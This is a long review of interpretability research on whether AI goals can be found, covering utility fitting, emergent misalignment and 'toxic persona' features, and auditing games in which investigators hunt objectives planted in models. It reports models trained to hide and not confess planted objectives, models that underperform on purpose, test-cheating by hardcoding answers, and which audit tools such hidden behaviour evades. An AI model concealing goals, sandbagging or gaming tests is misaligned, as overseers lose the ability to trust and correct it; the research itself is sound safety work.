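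The best evidence that the model had an aim nobody had given it came from its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues put a key in some grids that had no door to unlock. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves took it closer to the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Their map probes could not have revealed this, because their only labels were agent, goal, wall, open floor and padding.

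### A score for having some goal or other

Xu and Rivera took a more theory-first approach, starting with a definition of goal-directedness that didn't require them to know the goal. Their definition considers two ways to produce a policy, which is a rule for choosing moves. The first is to pick a policy at random, and the second is to invent a reward and find the policy that earns the most of it. A policy's score is p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that it came from the second method, so a policy with p = 0.9 scores 9.

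Researchers generated 10,000 toy worlds, each with ten states and four possible actions, and trained classifiers to estimate p. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Policies built to earn a reward stayed put less often and passed through states that gave them access to more other states. Earlier theoretical work had linked both tendencies to seeking power, so the definition seems to capture something about goals. But a high score doesn't identify the goal, since a mouse that seeks cheese and one that seeks a corner could both score highly.

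The researchers' experiment on language models was much less closely tied to theory. A classifier learned to recognise models trained on one random word instead of every word, and it correctly ranked models trained on ten words between the two. This is evidence that the classifier detected sparse training, but not that sparse training has much to do with goals.

### Ten American lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the largest attempt to apply an existing theory of agency. They assumed that a system has values in a meaningful sense if a utility function fits its preferences. They asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing the pairs from a set of 500 outcomes that included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property.

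Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and both variances are ½, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. The researchers fitted these numbers to some of a model's choices and checked whether they predicted the rest.

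The fit improved as models became more capable. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A less than 1 per cent of the time. Their utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utility of the possible results, as expected utility theory requires. Linear probes could predict the utilities from the models' activations. More capable models also had more similar utilities, probably because they had learned from much of the same text. This is some evidence that their values converge, or at least the values they state.

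Some of the preferences were disturbing. The utilities Mazeika and colleagues calculated for GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, though it might deny favouring either country if asked directly.

Coherence alone is weak evidence of a goal, because a program that always chose the option that came first alphabetically would never contradict itself. The results on gambles are harder to explain this way. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time, but these answers are still only stated preferences.

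### Preferences that don't motivate

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first repeated the preference questions with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese. In each prompt, they told the model that if its work was judged the best, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

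Judges who didn't know which outcome a model had been offered preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Offering that outcome didn't reliably improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Telling the models how important it was to perform well improved their work in 25 of the 28, so they were capable of doing better. They also did worse when success would fund something plainly harmful, so the promised outcomes could affect their work.

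This is strong evidence against treating a coherent ranking as a motive, but it doesn't show that the rankings have no effect. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, though the preferences had mixed or no effects on performance.

A model's choices seem to be a better guide to its goals than its answers to questionnaires. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites research in which different models stated almost the same values but often behaved in ways that didn't match those values. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), preferences inferred from models' decisions under uncertainty described their later actions substantially better than stated preferences did. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*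 (2026) reports that models seemed more concerned about others and the environment when researchers elicited their preferences directly than when they played strategic games.

Mazeika and colleagues used utility theory to decide what to measure, and they found what they were looking for. Researchers then needed further experiments to learn whether it worked as a goal, and in the writing tasks it did not. Even an exact theory can evidently leave the problem of recognizing goals unsolved if it describes something other than goals.

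### A villain in the activations

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) investigated this effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and also produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. A model trained on the car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

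The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare how active each feature was before and after the training. They took the 1,000 that had increased most, strengthened each in the original model, and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment. The method required a definition of misaligned answers and the usual assumptions of a sparse autoencoder, but no account of agents or goals.

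The feature with the strongest effect responded mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters in the text from which the feature was derived. Wang and colleagues called it a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other features responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

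Later work supports the finding. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model made up to 62 per cent of its answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for the origins of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant part of the model before any misaligned version existed. This makes it more likely that the persona is a cause of the misalignment and not just a description of the result.

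### Did agency theory miss the persona?

Altair's hypothesis includes a world model, a planner and values, but not personas. A persona combines many dispositions that a theory of agency would treat separately, such as breaking the law, giving dangerous advice and wanting power. This helps explain why training on car maintenance could affect a model's answers about banks.

The theory of prediction accommodates personas more easily. A model that predicts text has to estimate what kind of person is writing, much as a network that predicts mice has to estimate what each one seeks. Suppose that 1 per cent of writers are villains, who give bad advice half the time, and the rest give it 1 per cent of the time. After one piece of bad advice, the probability that the writer is a villain rises to 34 per cent, and after two independent pieces it is 96 per cent. Training isn't literally this calculation,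 but Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation, in which strengthening a bad character makes the bad advice in the training data more likely and also strengthens the character's other habits.

The pseudonymous writer janus had already described language models as simulating characters in 2022. The empiricists then showed which characters mattered in this case and where to find them in the network.

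### What a persona predicts

The persona feature was sometimes a useful warning sign. It was already more active when 5 per cent of the training data was bad, although the model still scored zero on the test for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad data reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the same test but had become more deceptive in other tests.

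A single persona doesn't predict everything. Strengthening the toxic feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, and models trained on different bad data misbehaved in different ways. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a more general pattern without relying on any one feature. They compared how often models showed a behaviour in the area where they learned it with how often they showed it elsewhere. On a suitable scale, the two rates fell roughly on a straight line, which was much the same across model families and sizes. Training for longer mostly moved models along this line. Training only the later layers made unsafe behaviour spread less.

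Researchers still disagree about what training on harmful data does to a model's personas. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that it damages the model's ability to keep characters apart, and not only moves the assistant towards a bad one. The paper proposes testing this by training a model on harmful data while preserving how it answers questionnaires in character. If the assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed distinct, the damage would not be necessary for the assistant to become harmful.

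Wang and colleagues point out that their case was fairly easy because they knew about the misbehaviour and had prompts that produced it. When they ranked features using only the training data, the toxic feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that had increased most. That is encouraging, but somebody would have had to read the descriptions and recognise which features mattered.

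### Whose preferences?

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) studied utilities and personas together. The researchers had two models choose between tasks paired from a pool of 6,000, fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and trained a linear probe to predict those utilities from activations. In Gemma-3-27B, pushing one task's activations along the probe's direction and the other's against it changed the probability of choosing the first task from about 1 per cent to 99 per cent. When the researchers told a model that it adored cheese, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese changed in line with the model's choices.

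*The Value Axis* (2026) describes a direction connected both to a model's preferences and to its confidence that it is on the right track. Pushing activations along it toward lower confidence made models backtrack more often. This direction is closer to a goal than the maze network's cheese channels, because it seems to represent how much the model favours something as well as what that thing is. Mice may have something comparable, since Rajcic and Søgaard cite an experiment in which neurons in mice tracked progress through a task. Such tracking could guide an animal to a goal without representing that goal explicitly.

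But a direction that represents favouring can track different goals depending on which character the model is playing. Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to play an evil character and ran the same probe, which they had trained on the model's ordinary behaviour. The probe had previously scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, but now it scored the harmful ones higher. A control probe that read only the text did not reverse, so the words of the conversation alone probably don't explain the change. The researchers found no clear sign of deeper preferences that all the characters shared. A safety team that used such a probe to check whether a model favoured harmless tasks would have to know which character the model was playing.

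## Can interpretability tools find an objective that was planted?

When researchers find a "toxic persona" in an ordinary language model, or a direction that seems to represent what the model favours, they have no known answer to check their description against. They can avoid this problem by testing their tools on something they already understand, as Jonas and Kording did with their chip. They build a mechanism or train an objective into a network, then count how often each rival tool gives the right answer.

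### Programs turned into networks

The surest way to know how a network works is to write it yourself. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. The paper compares ordinary interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without being able to point it at a familiar shape.

One of their programs reads a string of letters and computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For "xacx" the answers are 1, ½, ⅓ and ½. In the compiled network, one layer marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and a later layer averages the marks up to each position. The marks have their own place in the activations, so researchers can check whether a tool has located them correctly.

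Trained networks are less tidy than compiled ones. To make theirs more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained them to compress their activations into fewer dimensions. The letter-counting network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with its original 14. A network for sorting numbers also kept sorting almost perfectly but seemed to have changed its method. The compiled version used a separate dimension for each possible place in the sorted list, while the compressed one apparently used a single number. The researchers therefore no longer had an exact answer to check tools against. They advise treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum standard.

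Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, kept the known answer in networks that look more like ordinary trained ones. During training, they copied an intermediate value from a run on one input into a run on another, in both the program and the network, and trained the network to match the program's output. They also disturbed the parts of the network that the program didn't need, and penalised any change in the output. Without this second step, a network could pass the first test while still using parts that were supposed to be idle. They made 86 small transformers this way, one of which completes sentences like the one about Kristi and the mango.

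They then compared five methods for finding circuits on 16 of the networks. The best were ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, and a method that needs less computation because it estimates the effects of those interventions from gradients. Subnetwork probing did clearly worse. Earlier researchers had found it about as good as ACDC, but they had mostly judged both against circuits worked out by hand, which may be wrong. The new ranking may be inaccurate too. The gradients in these networks were unusually small, perhaps because of how Gupta and colleagues trained them, and this may have handicapped some of the methods that rely on gradients.

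### Scoring without an answer sheet

A network that runs one small program is much simpler than a language model. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares interpretability methods on both. It includes one network with a known circuit and four ordinary language models, which complete mango-type sentences, do arithmetic and answer two kinds of multiple-choice question.

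Nobody knows the true circuits in the ordinary models, so Mueller and colleagues score a circuit by how much of the model's behaviour it preserves when they replace everything outside it with activations from a different input:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is how strongly the network favors the right answer over a particular wrong one, N is the whole network, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. If m is 5 for the whole network, 4 for the circuit and 1 with everything replaced, f is 3/4. A method's score is the average distance of f from 1 across circuits of many sizes, so a perfect method scores 0. On the mango-type sentences, random circuits scored about 0.7. The best methods, which estimate each connection's effect from gradients in several small steps, scored between 0.01 and 0.04.

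These scores are impressive, but they show only that a circuit is enough to reproduce the behaviour. This kind of test couldn't identify which of Méloux and colleagues' 85 XOR circuits their network uses.

On the network with the known circuit, Mueller and colleagues could instead measure how well a method ranked real connections above irrelevant ones. The best method scored 0.81 out of 1. A method that measures each connection's effect exactly, rather than estimating it, had been among the best on GPT-2 but scored 0.28 here, worse than a random ranking. The method is slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer examples. It also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict what happens when several change together.

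The other half of the benchmark tests methods for finding a particular quantity. Mueller and colleagues propose an algorithm for each task and use the methods to search for activations that hold one of the algorithm's intermediate results, such as the carry in an addition. They score each candidate with the swapping test from causal abstraction.

Distributed alignment search did best overall. It takes the proposed algorithm and learns the directions that best fit it. When the quantity was a city's continent, the method's swaps in Gemma-2 2B had the expected effect 75 per cent of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 66 per cent for neurons and 64 per cent for sparse autoencoder features. Across the benchmark, sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than neurons, even though researchers had also used the proposed algorithm to choose which features to swap.

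So it helped to have a hypothesis about what was there, which gives some support to the view that theory should guide the search. But the hypotheses were about cities and sums, and the one about sums may have been wrong. No method did better than chance at finding the carry in Gemma, and the best result in any layer of Llama 3.1 8B was 65 per cent. Mueller and colleagues accept that these models may not contain a carry. Sutter and colleagues later found a "carry" feature in Llama that passed the swapping test, but Llama could add almost as well without it.

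This makes higher scores harder to interpret. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition to beat the benchmark's first results. One team added a non-linear step to distributed alignment search, which raised its score for continents in Llama from 75 to 83 per cent. Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible method may learn the quantity itself instead of finding it in the model. A simpler variant, which is less able to learn the quantity itself, scored 84 per cent. That is reassuring, but they still want further checks.

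### Three teams out of four

Researchers use auditing games to test whether people can find an objective in a model, rather than just a circuit that adds numbers. One group trains an objective into the model, and another group, who don't know what it is, try to find it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways its developers didn't intend, and to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams of human investigators to find it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) lists the tools of such audits as behavioural tests, data analysis and sparse autoencoders.

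The result shows that people can find a concealed objective without a formal definition of one. But four teams are too few to compare tools reliably, and nobody can play again once they know the answer. The result may also depend on what the model is hiding. In another game the same year, Jordan Taylor and colleagues used models that deliberately did worse on tests than they could. Investigators who could use only inputs and outputs failed to identify these models.

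Trenton Bricken and colleagues then replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the search from scratch any number of times. Researchers can now measure a tool by how much it improves an agent's chances of finding the planted objective, a method that *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls prominent.

### Fifty-six models that don't confess

Sheshadri and colleagues used this method on a much larger scale, planting 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some were obvious, such as always flattering the user, while others were subtle, such as favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy or giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. Not all of them were objectives in the everyday sense. Secretly trying to make users emotionally attached to the model seems like an objective, but becoming steadily peppier during a conversation may just be a habit.

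Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations in which an assistant displayed it, and half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers also trained every model not to confess to its behaviour, using a more effective method for half of them. There are 56 models in total, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, the two ways of planting them and the two ways of training against confession.

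The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. This scoring is generous, because one right guess and nine wrong ones count as a complete success, whereas nine false accusations would be a problem in a real audit.

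With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0 per cent. A second AI model wrote up to 100 openings for passages of text, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text, outside any conversation, where it might reveal things it had learned not to say as an assistant. With a similar tool, which had the model under investigation write the user's side of a conversation, the success rate was 53.2 per cent. When the investigator had to write the openings itself instead of leaving them to the second model, it did no better than with chat alone.

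The investigator had five white-box tools. One listed the sparse autoencoder features that were active while the model read 50 standard questions. Another, an activation oracle, was a language model trained to describe activations in words. The logit lens converted activations from partway through the model's computation into word predictions. The other two shifted the model's activations in a chosen direction, such as towards honesty, so the investigator could compare the altered replies with the normal ones.

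On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, chat alone succeeded in 40.2 per cent of runs, and the white-box tools averaged 46.9 per cent. They did worse on the other groups. This table gives their average effect in percentage points, compared with chat alone:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Weaker training against confessing | Stronger training against confessing |
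|---|---|---|
| From documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| From conversations | about 0 | −3.8 |

Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little in any group. Continuing plain text, a black-box tool, worked in 86.6 per cent of runs on the easiest group, probably because those models had learned their behaviour from plain text. On the hardest group, no tool of either kind beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat alone. A tool's rank therefore depends heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour. Anyone choosing a tool for a real audit would want to know which planting method produces behaviour most like a goal that nobody planted.

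Looking inside the model did sometimes help. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator discovered this in 1 run out of 16 with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, where features related to AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. Even in this case, though, it succeeded more often with the activation oracle (14 runs) and with each of two black-box tools (15 runs).

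### Why a good clue may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some tools produced relevant evidence without improving the investigator's results. They give three explanations.

The investigator often made little use of its tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue plain text but had to write the openings itself, it never tried the tool. When it could write the beginning of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.

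Some tools also misled the investigator. Models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on these false leads. Its overall success rate with this tool was 22.3 per cent, well below the rate for chat alone. Summaries of 50 conversations in which another program had tested the model caused a similar problem. The investigator pursued concerns mentioned in the summaries, such as self-preservation, and asked the model far fewer questions of its own.

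The third explanation is the most relevant to the dispute over theory. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the test cases and presenting it as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue for anyone who already suspects this kind of cheating, but also fits many other hypotheses. The investigator saw the feature, asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never considered that the model might be cheating in this way.

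This resembles the claim that researchers may find the right structure without recognising it. But to make the connection, the investigator needed to know how programmers cheat on tests, or to have a longer list of possible faults in a model, rather than a theory of agency. The problem also extends beyond white-box tools. The summaries for the peppy model plainly described its rising enthusiasm, but the investigator misread this as sycophancy. A more capable investigator might have done better with the same evidence, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that careful packaging of tools may matter less as agents improve.

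It's also hard to make a model with exactly one thing to find. In about a fifth of 11,060 transcripts from an early version of the experiment, the model went on to invent the user's next message. The researchers traced this to a mistake in their training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Llama also had quirks before the experiment, so an investigator could report a real fault other than the planted one and lose the game.

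### Subtracting what models share

A sparse autoencoder trained on one model lists thousands of features but doesn't show which are unusual. Wu and Che try to solve this by comparing the model with others.

They first train a single dictionary for four models, much as Ognev and colleagues did, and call it an atlas. To examine a fifth model, they leave the atlas unchanged and fit only a linear map **D**, which predicts the new model's activations **h** from the strengths **z** of the atlas features. Then they subtract the prediction:

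**r** = **h** − **Dz**

If the activations are (3, 1, 2) and the atlas predicts (3, 1, 0), subtracting the prediction leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 2). The subtraction should mostly remove what the new model shares with the others, so a small sparse autoencoder trained on the remainder only has to represent what is specific to the new model.

Wu and Che tested this on Mistral and Qwen, two open models with about seven billion parameters each, using an atlas that had never included the model being tested. They planted three objectives in each model: promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, advocating the epicycles of Ptolemy's astronomy, and slipping in support for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked features by how much more active each was in transcripts that showed the objective than in transcripts that didn't. A feature for the planted objective came first in every run.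 On Mistral, the best relevant feature ranked 12th on average with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th with a dictionary shared with just one other model.

That is a clear improvement in ranking, and it would save an investigator from reading many irrelevant features. But Wu and Che already had transcripts in which the model praised the mousse, and anyone with those transcripts can learn about the objective by reading them, whereas the investigator in *AuditBench* had to discover which questions to ask. The atlas method's top features also didn't separate the two sets of transcripts any more sharply than the rival methods' top features did.

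They then tested whether the features affected what the models wrote. Pushing the activations against the top six features at every step of writing reduced the planted behaviour from 100 per cent of answers to 59 per cent at a strength of 14, 5 per cent at 15 and none at 16. Wu and Che acknowledge that this intervention can make answers generic, and generic answers would leave out the dessert advertising anyway. The planted behaviour stayed at zero on the comparison prompts, but it had started at zero, so this doesn't show that the models could still answer well.

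The atlas also can't reveal an objective that all the models share. If developers used similar training data and rewards, and their models all acquired the same unwanted goal, that goal would become part of the atlas and be subtracted out. The method is therefore much better suited to finding an objective that one developer put into one model.

### A contest that theory didn't enter

Researchers built these tools from what they knew about how networks compute and learn, and from assumptions such as that features are directions, not from a theory of agency. The three successful teams in Anthropic's game, and the automated investigator in many of its runs, found the hidden objective without using a precise account of what a goal is. This is good evidence against the strong discovery claim, at least for objectives that people can easily put into words.

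The *AuditBench* result is less comfortable for empiricists who expect the answers to come from inside the network, because the most successful way to observe a model was to get it to write more text and read it. A team that followed Nanda, Engels and colleagues' pragmatic approach would have dropped nearly all the white-box tools. Taylor and colleagues' game shows the risk of going too far in that direction, since watching from outside wasn't enough to find models that underperformed on purpose.

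Theory-first researchers can fairly object that nobody tested what they propose. None of the tools in *AuditBench* looked for a planner, a representation of values or a replaceable target. The scoring also didn't require the investigator to distinguish a goal from a habit, which is the problem a theory of agency is supposed to solve. Every planted behaviour had a written description, and the investigator succeeded if one of its guesses matched. "It flatters the user" was correct whether the model flattered people out of habit or to get something from them, even though these two models would behave differently if flattery stopped working.

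The planted model might likewise be trying to get people to eat Lunaria Mousse, or it might just have learned to mention it when desserts come up. Turning down the relevant features would stop the mentions either way. A better test would replace the mousse in the model's activations with another dessert and check whether the model found new ways to promote it, suited to that dessert.

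## Do planted objectives tell us about goals that arise on their own?

Even if investigators could show that the model promoting Lunaria Mousse had a goal and not just a habit, the case would differ from one in which a goal arises by accident during ordinary training. Somebody had chosen the planted goal and could describe it in a sentence, and the investigators knew there was something to find. With an accidental goal, they would have no such description and couldn't be sure a goal existed. Planting an objective can also leave traces that ordinary training might not.

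### A cozy cat coffee

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models with planted traits, such as believing false facts about baking, giving risky financial advice or loving cats. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text. They then calculated

δ = average of (**h** after planting − **h** before planting)

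where **h** is the activations in the middle layer on one of the first few words of a passage. The passages had nothing to do with cakes or cats, but δ did. When the researchers translated it into words, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top words, depending on the kind of model, concerned the planted topic. When they added δ to the cat-loving model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it offered "a cozy cat coffee".

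An AI agent that had these results and could ask five questions identified the broad topic for 91 per cent of the models. The best agent without the results identified it for 39 per cent, even though it could ask 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents slightly better by keeping cake-related activations on all the time. When they removed δ, all three models they tested got worse at predicting those documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. Training a model to be a general chat assistant left few traces or none. Minder and colleagues therefore recommend mixing plenty of unrelated text into the training data, which greatly weakened the traces in their tests.

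But this remedy isn't dependable. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in two small language models, using seven training methods. One quirk was to mention submarines whenever the military came up. They adjusted the training so that different versions of a quirk appeared about equally often. Some versions were still far easier to read than others, and the training method that made one quirk easiest to read often didn't do so for another. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

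One of their methods was more realistic. They altered the data from a late stage of the model's original training, so that it learned the quirk along with everything else. The quirks this produced were usually among the hardest to read. They also trained models of a different design on the quirky models' answers. These new models showed the quirks about as often, but investigators with an activation oracle identified them only 16.3 per cent of the time, compared with 41.1 per cent for models trained directly. A quirk that nobody planted might be at least as hard to read, but these models had only about a billion parameters, so they are a weak basis for predictions about much larger ones.

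Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that crudely planting an objective can damage a model and make it harder to read, so researchers can't simply discount planted tests as too easy. They retrained 80 models that followed a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. The logit lens's results improved most on the models that had recovered the most general knowledge and conversational ability. In medical models with planted biases, the pattern depended on the bias. A racial bias was easier to read in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but a gender bias was harder to read in models that had kept more of their ability to chat.

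Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, also advise caution about extrapolating from narrow training, but they add that future misaligned models might share some of its effects. A tendency to scheme might be noticeable even when there is nothing to scheme about, so tools that detect such traces could still be useful.

### Why Gemma misread a function

In *Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026, Adam Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that nobody planted. They ran Google's Gemma 3 27B on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collected 30 replies to each prompt. Another AI model flagged unexpected behaviour. An AI investigator then edited the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways, collected 30 new replies for each version and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

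In one conversation, a user asked Gemma to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) gives a number from 2 to 11. Gemma's reply gave the range as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed max and min to a and b, the number of replies with this error fell from 26 of 30 to 1. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

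Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out claims that fell in between. The false claims were plausible because the investigator had thought those edits worth trying.

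Another AI model, the predictor, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that researchers had used successfully in earlier audits. The tools were the sparse autoencoder, the activation oracle, and a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of any activation it receives.

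The table shows how often each predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

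No tool helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The tools didn't help with a second target model either.

Karvonen and colleagues have a good explanation for the contrast with auditing games. If a model has a planted secret word, an investigator can look for an active concept that the conversation never mentions. In the cases Karvonen and colleagues studied, the cause was usually something in the prompt, such as a parameter called max. The predictor already had the prompt, but it lacked evidence of whether that feature produced the behaviour. The tools' outputs usually included both the feature and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. Among 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link for only three, or 0.6 per cent.

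A relevant concept can mislead without the link. One user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called xqc, which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. It had got this right without the descriptions. In other cases the descriptions corrected a mistake, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

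People often defend such tools as a source of hypotheses, which researchers can test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved oddly. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time.

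They admit several limits. Anyone who can edit the prompt can get the answer by running the experiment, so the test is only a stand-in for cases where nobody can run it. All the behaviours were common and had causes that an edit could isolate. The tools only read activations, and a method that traces circuits or weights might do better. Nobody knows the best score a predictor could achieve without running the experiment.

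Misreading a function also isn't much like pursuing a goal. If a model had the same goal in every conversation, editing one prompt might not remove it, and the goal, like a planted secret, might show up as a concept that the conversation doesn't explain. The result is strong evidence that success in auditing games doesn't carry over to explaining ordinary behaviour, but weaker evidence about hidden goals.

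The predictor also wasn't allowed to change activations, since that would come close to running the experiment. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) show what such changes can reveal in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They asked models to judge people's accounts of their own conduct, sometimes adding a suggestion that the writer was in the wrong. The suggestion affected a small Gemma model's verdicts, but the model acknowledged it in only four of 500 replies. By altering activations, the researchers traced much of the suggestion's influence to the words of the question and to blank spaces and line breaks in the reply. The other tools missed this kind of causal link, but here the researchers had added the suggestion themselves and knew which cause to trace.

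### Finding flaws in healthy models

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, compared planted flaws with unplanned discoveries in one study. They trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes, then made three flawed copies of each. A flawed copy could underestimate the risk for some group of patients, reverse the effect of a risk factor, or add a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay. GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times, and in the main test it could see only their predictions.

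It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and listed it first in 68. But the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, and a simple program written to find those kinds caught all 24 flaws.

The auditor did much worse on the clean models, where nothing had been planted. It reported at least one problem in 21 of its 24 runs on these models, and in 11 of those runs Liu and Yang couldn't find the first problem it listed anywhere in the model. Across all the models, 60 per cent of the reports they could check failed a test they had set in advance, though most of the failed reports described something real but small.

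The auditor also listed 601 relationships in the clean models that doctors wouldn't expect. Only 11 per cent held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of random pairs and 28 per cent of the relationships from a standard statistical scan. The scan had the advantage of a shorter list with only its strongest candidates. After Liu and Yang removed relationships that failed a check on the original patients, 33 per cent of the auditor's and 30 per cent of the scan's held in the later patients.

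The auditor may still have read the models correctly, because a model can contain a relationship that is only noise in its training data. The false alarms on clean models are more directly relevant to the search for goals, and the scoring Sheshadri and colleagues used would not have exposed them.

### Does the test assume the answer?

A theory-first researcher can object that to plant an objective, as all these tests do, somebody must already have a concept of it, know how to train it into a model and know what would count as finding it. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly object that measures of goal-directedness, both behavioural and internal, assume that people can list the possible goals and specify them well enough to test for them. A team could pass every planted test and still fail to recognise a goal unlike any that people had thought to plant.

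The objection also applies in part to Karvonen and colleagues' test. They used an AI judge to discard claims with explanations that were too vague, for example that several elements of a story together made the model choose a certain name. People may lack the right concept for some of these cases. The tools didn't help on the unfiltered claims either, so the filter doesn't explain the negative result. But whoever writes the claims still has to describe the behaviour and the edit in words.

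The objection is right about what passing such a test shows, but it doesn't show that tools built on a theory of agency would do better. Nobody has yet tried one of those tools on such a test.

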